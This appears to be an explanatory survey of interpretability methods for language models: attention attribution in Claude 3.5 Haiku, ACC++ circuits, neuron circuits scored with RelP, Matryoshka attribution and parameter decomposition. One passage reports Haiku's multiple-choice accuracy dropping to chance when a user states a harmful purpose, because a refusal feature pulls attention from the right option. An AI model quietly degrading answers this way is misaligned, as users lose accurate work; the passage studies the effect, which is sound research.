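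For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried the name to the end of the prompt attended both to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers weakened the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in the keys of the selected heads. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because other heads otherwise compensate for the loss.

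The researchers also asked how the model had linked "Sally" to the information that it was an aunt's name. Another group of heads had attended from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it, mainly because features for first names matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads copied the title to the name. Together the two steps supply the explanation missing from the original graph, except for the role of position, which presumably matters when a text mentions several titles and names.

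For the multiple-choice question, the key came from "correct answer" features at the option 1945, and the query came from features signalling that the model has to give a multiple-choice answer. A constant part of the query also favoured correct answers, whatever the context. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, and report that the results confirmed the mechanism. The "correct answer" features themselves seemed to draw on features for the end of World War II and for 1945 in that context, but error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. The graph therefore now shows how Haiku selected the option it had marked as correct, but only partly explains why it marked that option.

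### When the attention heads do the checking

Attention can help determine an answer as well as fetch it. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. In both cases, the deciding features received input from much the same kinds of features at the word "banana", but clearly different heads carried that input. One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another attends when they don't. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A graph that holds attention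 fixed would not explain how these heads make such distinctions.

Pairs of features can also lower attention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model had usually identified the right answer. But a query feature for refusing and offering an alternative interacted with key features for harmful content, which reduced attention to the right option. In one of the heads that normally select the answer, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. Steering against the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, even when applied only to the queries of some middle-layer heads.

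Other models may not choose options this way, or may also use another mechanism. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model cannot mark an option as correct while reading it if the question comes later. Yet with the options first, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 92% of a set of easy questions correctly, compared with 99% in the usual order. The heads that contributed most directly to the answer were nearly the same in both cases, though the post acknowledges that the same heads could take part in two mechanisms. These tests don't contradict the explanation of Haiku's answer to the question about the war, where the question came first and steering supported the explanation. But they make it risky to assume that language models in general answer multiple-choice questions this way.

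### What a list of pairs leaves out

A list of feature pairs explains one score, but the attention weight depends on the scores of all positions. QK attribution can also be run on the competing positions, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to identify the important ones. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *HeadVis*, a follow-up on a tool for inspecting heads, that they would miss any rule of the form "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" if they studied only one pair of positions at a time.

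Correct explanations of individual examples also don't establish a general rule. Luger and colleagues examined an attention head in Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs they found on individual examples suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried all the years in one prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit the attributions had not shown.

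The features can still reveal causes that aren't apparent from the words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The strongest pair joined a feature for Ivory Coast with a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature to the "a" from the name of a Zambian organisation. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This fitted a pattern they had found in other sentences, where the head attends between places that don't belong together.

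A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, although they had no confirmed example in a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has since described pieces of weight matrices that appear to direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once.

### Removing signals until the attention falls

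Franco and colleagues traced their per-prompt circuits for the "Mary and John" sentences with ACC++, a method that needs neither trained features nor a contrast prompt. It improves on ACC (attention-causal communication), which Franco and Crovella introduced in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). In place of features, ACC++ uses the singular directions of the QK matrix, the pairs u_k and v_k, with strengths σ_k, into which the matrix splits. The procedure works backwards from the answer:

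1. Choose a head that directly affects the answer's logit, and two positions i and j such that the head attends strongly from i to j.
2. Write the residual stream at position i as the sum of the outputs o_c of all earlier components c, which are the token embedding, the attention heads and the MLP blocks.
3. Project each output onto each direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, which adds (o_c · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x(j)) to the score of position j. Together, the candidates add up to the exact score.
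4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
5. Remove the candidate with the highest estimate and recompute the attention weight. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold, and keep the removed candidates as the signals that caused the attention.
6. Search in the same way for signals in the keys, using the directions v_k.
7. Repeat the procedure for each attention head that sent a signal, until no heads are left to explain.

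The third step assumes that singular directions correspond to something meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines this assumption in a toy model, where one can compare the learned features directly with the head's weights.

The fourth step accounts for competition between positions. It uses integrated gradients, which means gradually raising all the scores from zero to their actual values. At each point, a candidate's contribution to the chosen position counts only to the extent that it exceeds the candidate's attention-weighted average contribution to all positions. In the earlier example, the scores were 7 for "Sally" and 5 for "visiting". Suppose one candidate signal adds 4 to both scores, and another adds 3 to "Sally" and 1 to "visiting". The first signal adds more to the score for "Sally", but its estimate is zero because removing it leaves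 scores of 3 and 1, which still give "Sally" 88% of the attention. Removing the second signal leaves both scores at 4 and reduces that share to 50%.

The method keeps removing signals until the attention falls, so it can also find several signals within one head that back each other up. However, it doesn't update its estimates during the search, so the set it finds may not be the smallest possible.

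The threshold is a multiple of the share each position would get if the head attended equally to all positions. Franco and colleagues set it at 2.5 times that share for the "Mary and John" sentences. With 20 positions, an equal share is 5%, so the search stops when the attention weight falls below 12.5%. A lower multiple gives a larger circuit, and the researchers have no general rule for choosing the multiple.

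### Smaller circuits, with labels of mixed quality

ACC++ made the circuits much smaller than its predecessor did, especially in the largest of the three models. These are the averages for the "Mary and John" task, with the share of signals that passed a test of interpretability:

| Model | Nodes: ACC | Nodes: ACC++ | Edges: ACC | Edges: ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
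| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Franco and colleagues attribute the improvement to changing two things about ACC. ACC selected components and directions separately, so its signals often covered many directions. It also used a linear approximation of the softmax, so it included components with no real effect on the attention. The smaller circuits matched those from earlier studies about as well as the larger circuits did.

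A circuit with 215 edges is small enough to read if the edges have good labels. To produce the labels, the researchers showed a language model the 40 text passages in which a signal was strongest and had it write a description. A second model then judged whether the description fitted each passage in a set of 20 strong passages and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones.

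This test is easy to pass, and Franco and colleagues present it as a way to tell signals from noise, not as a measure of how good the descriptions are. The second model's median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2 small and 60% for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparable figure for features from sparse autoencoders was 76%. In Gemma 2 2B, the only one of the three models close to a useful size, more than two-thirds of the signals failed the test.

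### Does the answer depend on the attention?

The search in ACC++ ends when one head stops attending to one position, whether or not the model's answer would change. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads for its name movers, so a set of signals could fully explain why a name mover attends to "Mary" even though the model would still answer "Mary" without those signals.

Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately by removing some of the signals from the residual stream while the models completed "Mary and John" sentences. This changed performance more than removing random signals did, although the stream hardly changed (its cosine similarity to the original was close to 0.99). This is good evidence that many of the signals matter for the answer. Testing a whole circuit would also require keeping only the traced signals and checking whether the model still prefers "Mary".

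The trace also stops at the MLP blocks. It can show that an MLP block sent a signal, but not what caused the block to send it. Attribution graphs can trace through MLP blocks, but they don't explain where the model directs its attention.

Some tools now try to close both gaps. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made for Qwen3-1.7B by replacing both the MLP layers and the attention layers with trained substitutes. For each attention unit, the graph lists the pairs of features that contributed most to where it attends. Another approach changes the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after a GPT-2 model received extra training for sparse attention, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90% of the attribution.

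Many new tracing methods still keep attention fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to an image generator, leaves the causes of attention to future work as "a separate, harder problem". *ADAG* (2026), which builds its graphs from the model's own neurons, also blocks the gradients through queries and keys.

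## Can the model's own neurons be used, without training a second model?

Transcoder features come from a second network, which someone has to train and which only approximates the model. MLP neurons are part of the model itself, so a circuit built from them has no error nodes. Researchers mostly avoided them because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

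Early attempts to label the neurons of language models went badly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

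Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, mention two other objections, that a concept can look different from one layer to the next and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image network AlexNet, neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand than those from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. When Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, they tried neurons as an alternative to transcoder features and got worse results.

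Some of this evidence depends on which numbers inside the model researchers count as neurons and how they pick the important ones. Arora and colleagues changed both and got neuron circuits about as small as circuits made of learned features.

### Neurons before the down-projection

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a gated MLP block in each of its 32 layers. The block reads a vector x from the residual stream and computes

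h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

output = W_down h

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. SiLU(z) is z · σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU therefore leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The entries of h are the activations of the block's 14,336 neurons. The down-projection, W_down, turns these activations into a vector of 4,096 entries, which the block adds to the stream.

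Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with learned features had treated the entries of the output vector, after the down-projection, as the neurons. Each of those entries mixes contributions from all the real neurons. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 3 writes in the direction (1, −2, 2, 1), adding (3, −6, 6, 3) to the stream. A circuit can include this contribution with one unit if its units are taken before the down-projection, but it needs four if they are taken after, and in Llama it could need 4,096.

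The entries of the output vector are also fairly arbitrary. Later layers read the stream through matrices, so rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model. This doesn't work for h, because SiLU acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues suspect that this makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. They also found that the scores of the real neurons contain more extreme values, so a few high-scoring neurons can account for more of the output.

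### How RelP scores a neuron

With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. Integrated gradients also needed ten backward passes, one for each step of its average, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues developed the same method independently at about the same time and gave it the name RelP.

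RelP runs the model normally and changes only how it computes the gradients. It treats three quantities as constants:

| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Each entry divided by a measure of the vector's size | The measure of size |
| Attention | A weighted sum over token positions | The attention weights |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | σ(z) |

The local replacement model behind an attribution graph also holds the first two constant. Holding the third constant makes the neurons themselves linear for one prompt, so no transcoder is needed.

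A small example shows why RelP can work better than the ordinary gradient. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero and z gets no credit for the output. RelP treats σ(−1.28) as a constant, about 0.22, and credits z with −1.28 × 0.22, or about −0.28, which is the whole output.

The multiplication in the gated MLP needs a further correction. Once σ is constant, a neuron's activation is s · g · u, where s is the fixed value of σ, and g and u are the neuron's entries in W_gate x and W_up x. Suppose s = 0.88, g = 2 and u = 3, so the activation is 5.28. The gradient with respect to g is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, and multiplying it by g gives g a credit of 5.28. The same calculation gives u another 5.28, so the total credit is twice the activation. RelP's half rule divides both gradients by two, which makes the credits add up to 5.28.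 Without this rule, the credit would double every time a path went through an MLP block.

The score of a neuron v on a prompt x is then its activation times the modified gradient:

RelP(v) = v(x) × ∂m/∂v

Here m is the quantity to explain, such as the logit difference. If the researcher has a contrast prompt x′, the first factor becomes v(x) − v(x′).

With the half rule, the scores obey the conservation rule from layer-wise relevance propagation. That doesn't guarantee that they are right, so they still need to be tested against the behavior of the unmodified model. Like an attribution graph, RelP can't explain why a head attended where it did.

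### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues ran this test on grammatical agreement, which Marks and colleagues had used for their feature circuits. It has four kinds of sentence:

| Sentence so far | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

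For each kind, they scored every neuron on 300 training pairs. Each pair consists of a sentence and a version of it in which the relevant noun is switched between singular and plural. They averaged the scores, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and measured its faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. For comparison, they did the same with the outputs of the MLP blocks, the outputs of the attention blocks, the residual stream, and features from sparse autoencoders that another group had trained for this model.

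With integrated gradients, circuits of real neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs. The factor was similar in Gemma 2 2B. With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, although the model has almost 460,000 neurons at each token position. RelP also slightly improved the scores of features from MLP outputs, but not those of features from the residual stream.

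The result doesn't depend on using contrast prompts to score neurons, which matters for explaining arbitrary prompts. When the researchers scored neurons on the original sentences alone, the real neurons still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. However, the evaluation still compared the right verb with a wrong one that someone had chosen.

The experiment doesn't show that the 200 neurons fully explain how Llama chooses a verb. It ablated only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads kept moving information about the subject. The logit difference also measures only the choice between two forms of one verb, so anything that makes the model produce a verb at all raises both logits and cancels out.

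These are also task circuits, since each comes from scores averaged over 300 pairs. Li and Subramani found that a task circuit made of neurons covers only about 4% of the circuit for a single input. Their circuit for each input contained 10% of all neurons, so 4% of it is still around 900 neurons in the smallest of their models. Both results could hold if a few hundred neurons are important on every input while most of the others vary.

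### The connections and the labels

A circuit also needs edges between its neurons. Arora and colleagues used RelP again to estimate how much each of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons contributed to the later ones. They then divided each contribution by the later neuron's activation and multiplied the result by that neuron's score. If a neuron contributes 3 of a later neuron's activation of 4, and the later neuron has a score of 2, the edge between them has a weight of 3/4 × 2 = 1.5.

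They tried two versions of this. One counted every path between two neurons, including paths through other neurons, and the other counted only direct effects. The direct version worked better and reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges, out of up to 500,000 candidates per example. Although these circuits contain few neurons, they have too many connections for anyone to read the graph.

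The labels also vary in quality. The researchers used descriptions that a language model had written in earlier work to examine a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The overall pattern made sense. At the subject, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. At the last word before the verb, they were in very late layers and promoted a verb form. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages.

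The most important neuron at the subject has two roles. Its negative activations correspond to English plural subjects such as "they", and its positive activations correspond, less consistently, to Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Researchers now usually label the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles. Several of the automatic descriptions, including one about the word "Times", had no visible connection to grammar. A person had to look at the example texts to see what some of these neurons were doing.

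Addition allows a stricter check because one can test every problem in a given range. Arora and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, they looked for neurons whose scores separate sums with that digit from the rest. They measured the chance that a random sum with the digit gets a higher score than a random sum without it, so a neuron at 0.5 does not separate them. For all ten digits, they found neurons at or above 0.9 or at or below 0.1, which is equally informative because the score's sign can be reversed. They also found neurons for the tens digit and for whether the answer is odd or even.

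Lindsey and colleagues had used a transcoder with 30 million features to find features for the last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The neuron result comes from a different model, so the two can't be compared directly, but it shows that finding such units doesn't always require a transcoder. The neuron search did rely on knowing which property to look for. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers instead traced the neurons and then grouped them by their descriptions.

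### Was the comparison with transcoders fair?

Ameisen and colleagues had selected only neurons whose activity was above a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that this isn't the relevant comparison, because a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and adds 0.01 to the logit difference per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 1 and adds 2 per unit. A threshold of 5 would keep the first neuron, which contributes 0.1, and discard the second, which contributes 2. Some neurons in Llama are always active, and Arora and colleagues removed 12 of them by hand from their case studies because they appeared in every circuit and seemed to carry no specific information.

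A fairer test would use the same gradient-based tracing on both neurons and transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues didn't report such a test, but neurons would probably do better in it than they did with a threshold.

Even then, it would be unclear whether neurons work as well as a cross-layer transcoder, because Arora and colleagues compared them with sparse autoencoders, which are weaker tools for tracing. A neuron also writes to the stream only in its own layer, so a graph of neurons can't merge the repeated steps that a cross-layer transcoder merges, and its paths are probably longer.

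### Attribution methods on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test suite from 2025, compares methods for finding circuits on the same models and tasks. Its units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so it tests the scoring methods and not the choice of neurons as units. One of its measures takes circuits of many sizes and averages how far their faithfulness is from 1, so lower is better. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B that Arora and colleagues report:

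| Method | "Mary and John" | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science questions (easy) | Science questions (hard) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
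| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP is among the best methods here, but on average it only ties with ordinary attribution patching, which also needs only one backward pass. So its advantage on the agreement task doesn't extend to large units.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September, take a different approach and learn the scores by training. Every unit starts with a score of zero. Each training step then works as follows:

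1. Draw a random budget k, the number of units to keep.
2. Add the same constant to all scores and put the results through the sigmoid function. Choose the constant so that the resulting values, the mask, add up to k.
3. Run the model with each unit's activation set to a mixture of its normal value and its value on a contrast prompt. A mask value of 0.9 means 90% normal and 10% contrast.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to strengthen that preference.

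Suppose four units have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. For a budget of 2, the constant is 0 and the mask values are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. For a budget of 1, the constant drops to about −1.7 and every mask value falls, but the order stays the same, so a single training run ranks the units for circuits of every size. The smaller circuits therefore sit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name.

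Older methods that learn masks, including the gates Wang, Su and colleagues trained for each image in 2018, penalize the size of the circuit. Someone has to tune that penalty, and each setting gives a circuit of only one size. Training such masks at many sizes took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution and gave worse results.

Matryoshka attribution came first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with a score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes, with no penalty for exceeding 1. Circuits that matched the model perfectly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the whole model did, presumably because they left out parts that work against that answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The training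 procedure rewards this. The result is impressive if the goal is to find a small part of the model that performs a task well, but it is weaker evidence that the circuits describe what the whole model does.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the score can grow without limit and that large circuits dominate it. So they added a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, the method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the units. Where it was behind, it moved ahead of integrated gradients when the researchers drew small budgets more often during training.

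The larger obstacle to explaining one decision is that the method learns one set of scores for a whole dataset of paired prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues suggest training another network to predict scores for each prompt, but leave this to future work. RelP can already score a single prompt without a contrast.

### How many neurons have a single job?

Small circuits are only useful as explanations if people can understand the neurons in them. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that people mostly can. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single function.

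In this account, many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things began by detecting one thing and then expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Other neurons seem to detect unrelated things because the tools used to study them are imperfect. A neuron for the *Titanic* gave this impression because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

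Cammarata also disputes the evidence from early image networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a network from 2014, were easy to interpret. In a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. If the architecture explains the difference, the poor results for AlexNet, an even older network, may be weak evidence about current models. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that gated MLPs may let a model store more features while keeping its activity sparse.

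*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by role. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

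AI agents labeled each neuron by running experiments on it and writing a description. In one test of these labels, another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy test because random text seldom has anything to do with a neuron's subject. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, token by token. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron, so the descriptions carry information about strong activations but don't fully replace the neuron.

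Shone and Dunlap, in a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, interpret a neuron by its output instead of by what activates it. They translate each neuron's fixed output vector into words with the J-lens, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2026 for reading the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 promotes "John" both on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and on one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. The neuron's output has a single function, but the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and its automatic description doesn't mention John.

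In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers left their meaning roughly the same in most of those layers. Facts depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

This 1% isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90% because they measure different things. Knowing what a neuron writes helps explain its effect on the answer. Tracing the decision back to the prompt also requires knowing why the neuron was active, and the "John" neuron can be active for different reasons. Neuron outputs are still useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

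If most neurons are readable, superposition may be less of a problem than researchers feared, at least in the MLP blocks. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream, where space is short, but not into the neurons. Compressing features everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

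The sharpest criticism concerns how few neurons a model really needs. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a pseudonymous group, repeats Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In larger models the share was smaller, but the number was higher:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
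|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% also looks less striking because the original test did not touch the model's shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. None of this shows that the neurons are unreadable, and the group has yet to test the labels.

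The 200 neurons from the agreement test account only for the preference for "are" over "is". Keeping all of a large model's next-token predictions nearly intact takes hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for a person to read even if each had a single, well-described function.

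## Can the responsible part be found among the weights?

A graph of neurons or features doesn't show which weights produced the activations in it. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP neuron reads the residual stream through two rows of 4,096 weights each. A small part of those rows may account for the neuron's activation on one prompt, while the rest matters for other inputs. Goodfire studies weights because reading a model's activations doesn't explain how the model computed them.

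The connections in transcoder graphs come from the transcoder's weights, not the model's, so they can include shortcuts like those described in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. Using pieces of the model's own weights makes such shortcuts less likely, because any combination of those pieces is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

In the literal sense, a subnetwork would be the smallest set of weights that still gives the same output on a given input when all the other weights are removed. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one part of the network.

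### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Take a layer that multiplies a vector of two numbers by a matrix W with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). For the input (1, 1), the output is (4, 4). Setting any of the four weights to zero changes this output, so no smaller set of individual weights will do. But W is also the sum of two simpler matrices, A with the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and B with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1):

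| Input | Output of W | Output of A alone | Output of B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

On the input (1, 1), A does everything and one could delete B. On (1, −1) it is the other way round.

A and B are rank-one matrices, so each is the product of two vectors, uvᵀ. The vector v determines what the piece reads from the input, and u determines what it writes to the output. For A, v is (1, 1) and u is (2, 2). The dot product of v with the input (1, 1) is 2, so A writes 2 × (2, 2) = (4, 4).

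One could also split W into its two columns, but then the layer would need both pieces for both inputs. If its inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the columns would be the better choice. The right pieces therefore depend on the inputs as well as on the matrix. For a real weight matrix, the sum is

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

and each term is a parameter subcomponent. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The singular directions that Franco and colleagues used to split the QK matrix don't have this freedom. They follow from the matrix alone, are always perpendicular, and can't outnumber its dimensions.

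Methods for finding subcomponents developed quickly. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call the earlier attribution-based version impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. They stored each subcomponent as a rank-one matrix to save memory, and tested which ones an input needs by removing random amounts of the others. This worked mainly on toy models. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy induction model, and found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball in a single layer of GPT-2 small. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and others at Goodfire introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and used it to split every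 attention and MLP matrix of a small language model.

### Which pieces does an input need?

VPD trains the subcomponents to meet four requirements:

- They add up to the original weights. Any remainder goes into an extra piece, which training keeps small and which the model must always be able to do without.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any set that includes the needed subcomponents gives the same output, whatever else it contains.
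- Each subcomponent is simple. It has rank one, and a penalty discourages subcomponents that the model needs very often, since these may combine several unrelated jobs.

The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose someone splits the matrix W from the example into B, two copies of A, and −A, which still add up to W, and claims that the first copy of A handles the input (1, 1) and the second handles (2, 2). The first copy alone gives the right output for (1, 1). But turning on the second copy as well changes the output to (8, 8), so the claim that (1, 1) doesn't need the second copy fails the test. Without this requirement, a decomposition could consist of one memorised piece for every training example and explain nothing about how the network works.

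Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on some text and record its activations.
2. Feed the activations to a second network, which gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and on.
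4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure how far its predictions have moved from the original ones.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce this difference and the importances.

VPD picks some values of r at random, as in the stochastic version, and others with an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values that damage the predictions most. In the example, random values would often let the unneeded second copy of A and the −A partly cancel. An adversary would switch one of them fully on and the other off. The researchers found that after training without an adversary, some masks made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

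This method still requires training a second network, which assigns the importances. By its listed dimensions, that network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it was built for. However, it only selects among pieces of the model's own weights.

### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 matrices and used about 10,000. At an average token position, the model needed 205 of them.

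With all subcomponents on, the prediction loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. With only the needed ones on, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the importance threshold for counting a subcomponent as needed. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training, so the 205 subcomponents leave out a noticeable part of what the model does.

The requirement that any larger set must also work held only against a weak adversary. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the predictions were useless. The researchers don't want perfect robustness, because a strong enough adversary can combine tiny side effects from parts of the network that play no real role on an input. But they expect a better method could achieve much more robustness than this one.

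In a comparison on the model's MLP layers, VPD lost less accuracy than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same number of active units. But VPD was trained to match the model's final output, which gave it an advantage over transcoders, which are normally trained to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same range of objectives, VPD's lead disappeared, although it still did better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training.

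VPD's subcomponents were about as readable as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. To measure readability, they gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

A clearer advantage is that VPD doesn't split general features into ever narrower ones, as larger transcoders do. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). The transcoders used almost all their extra features.

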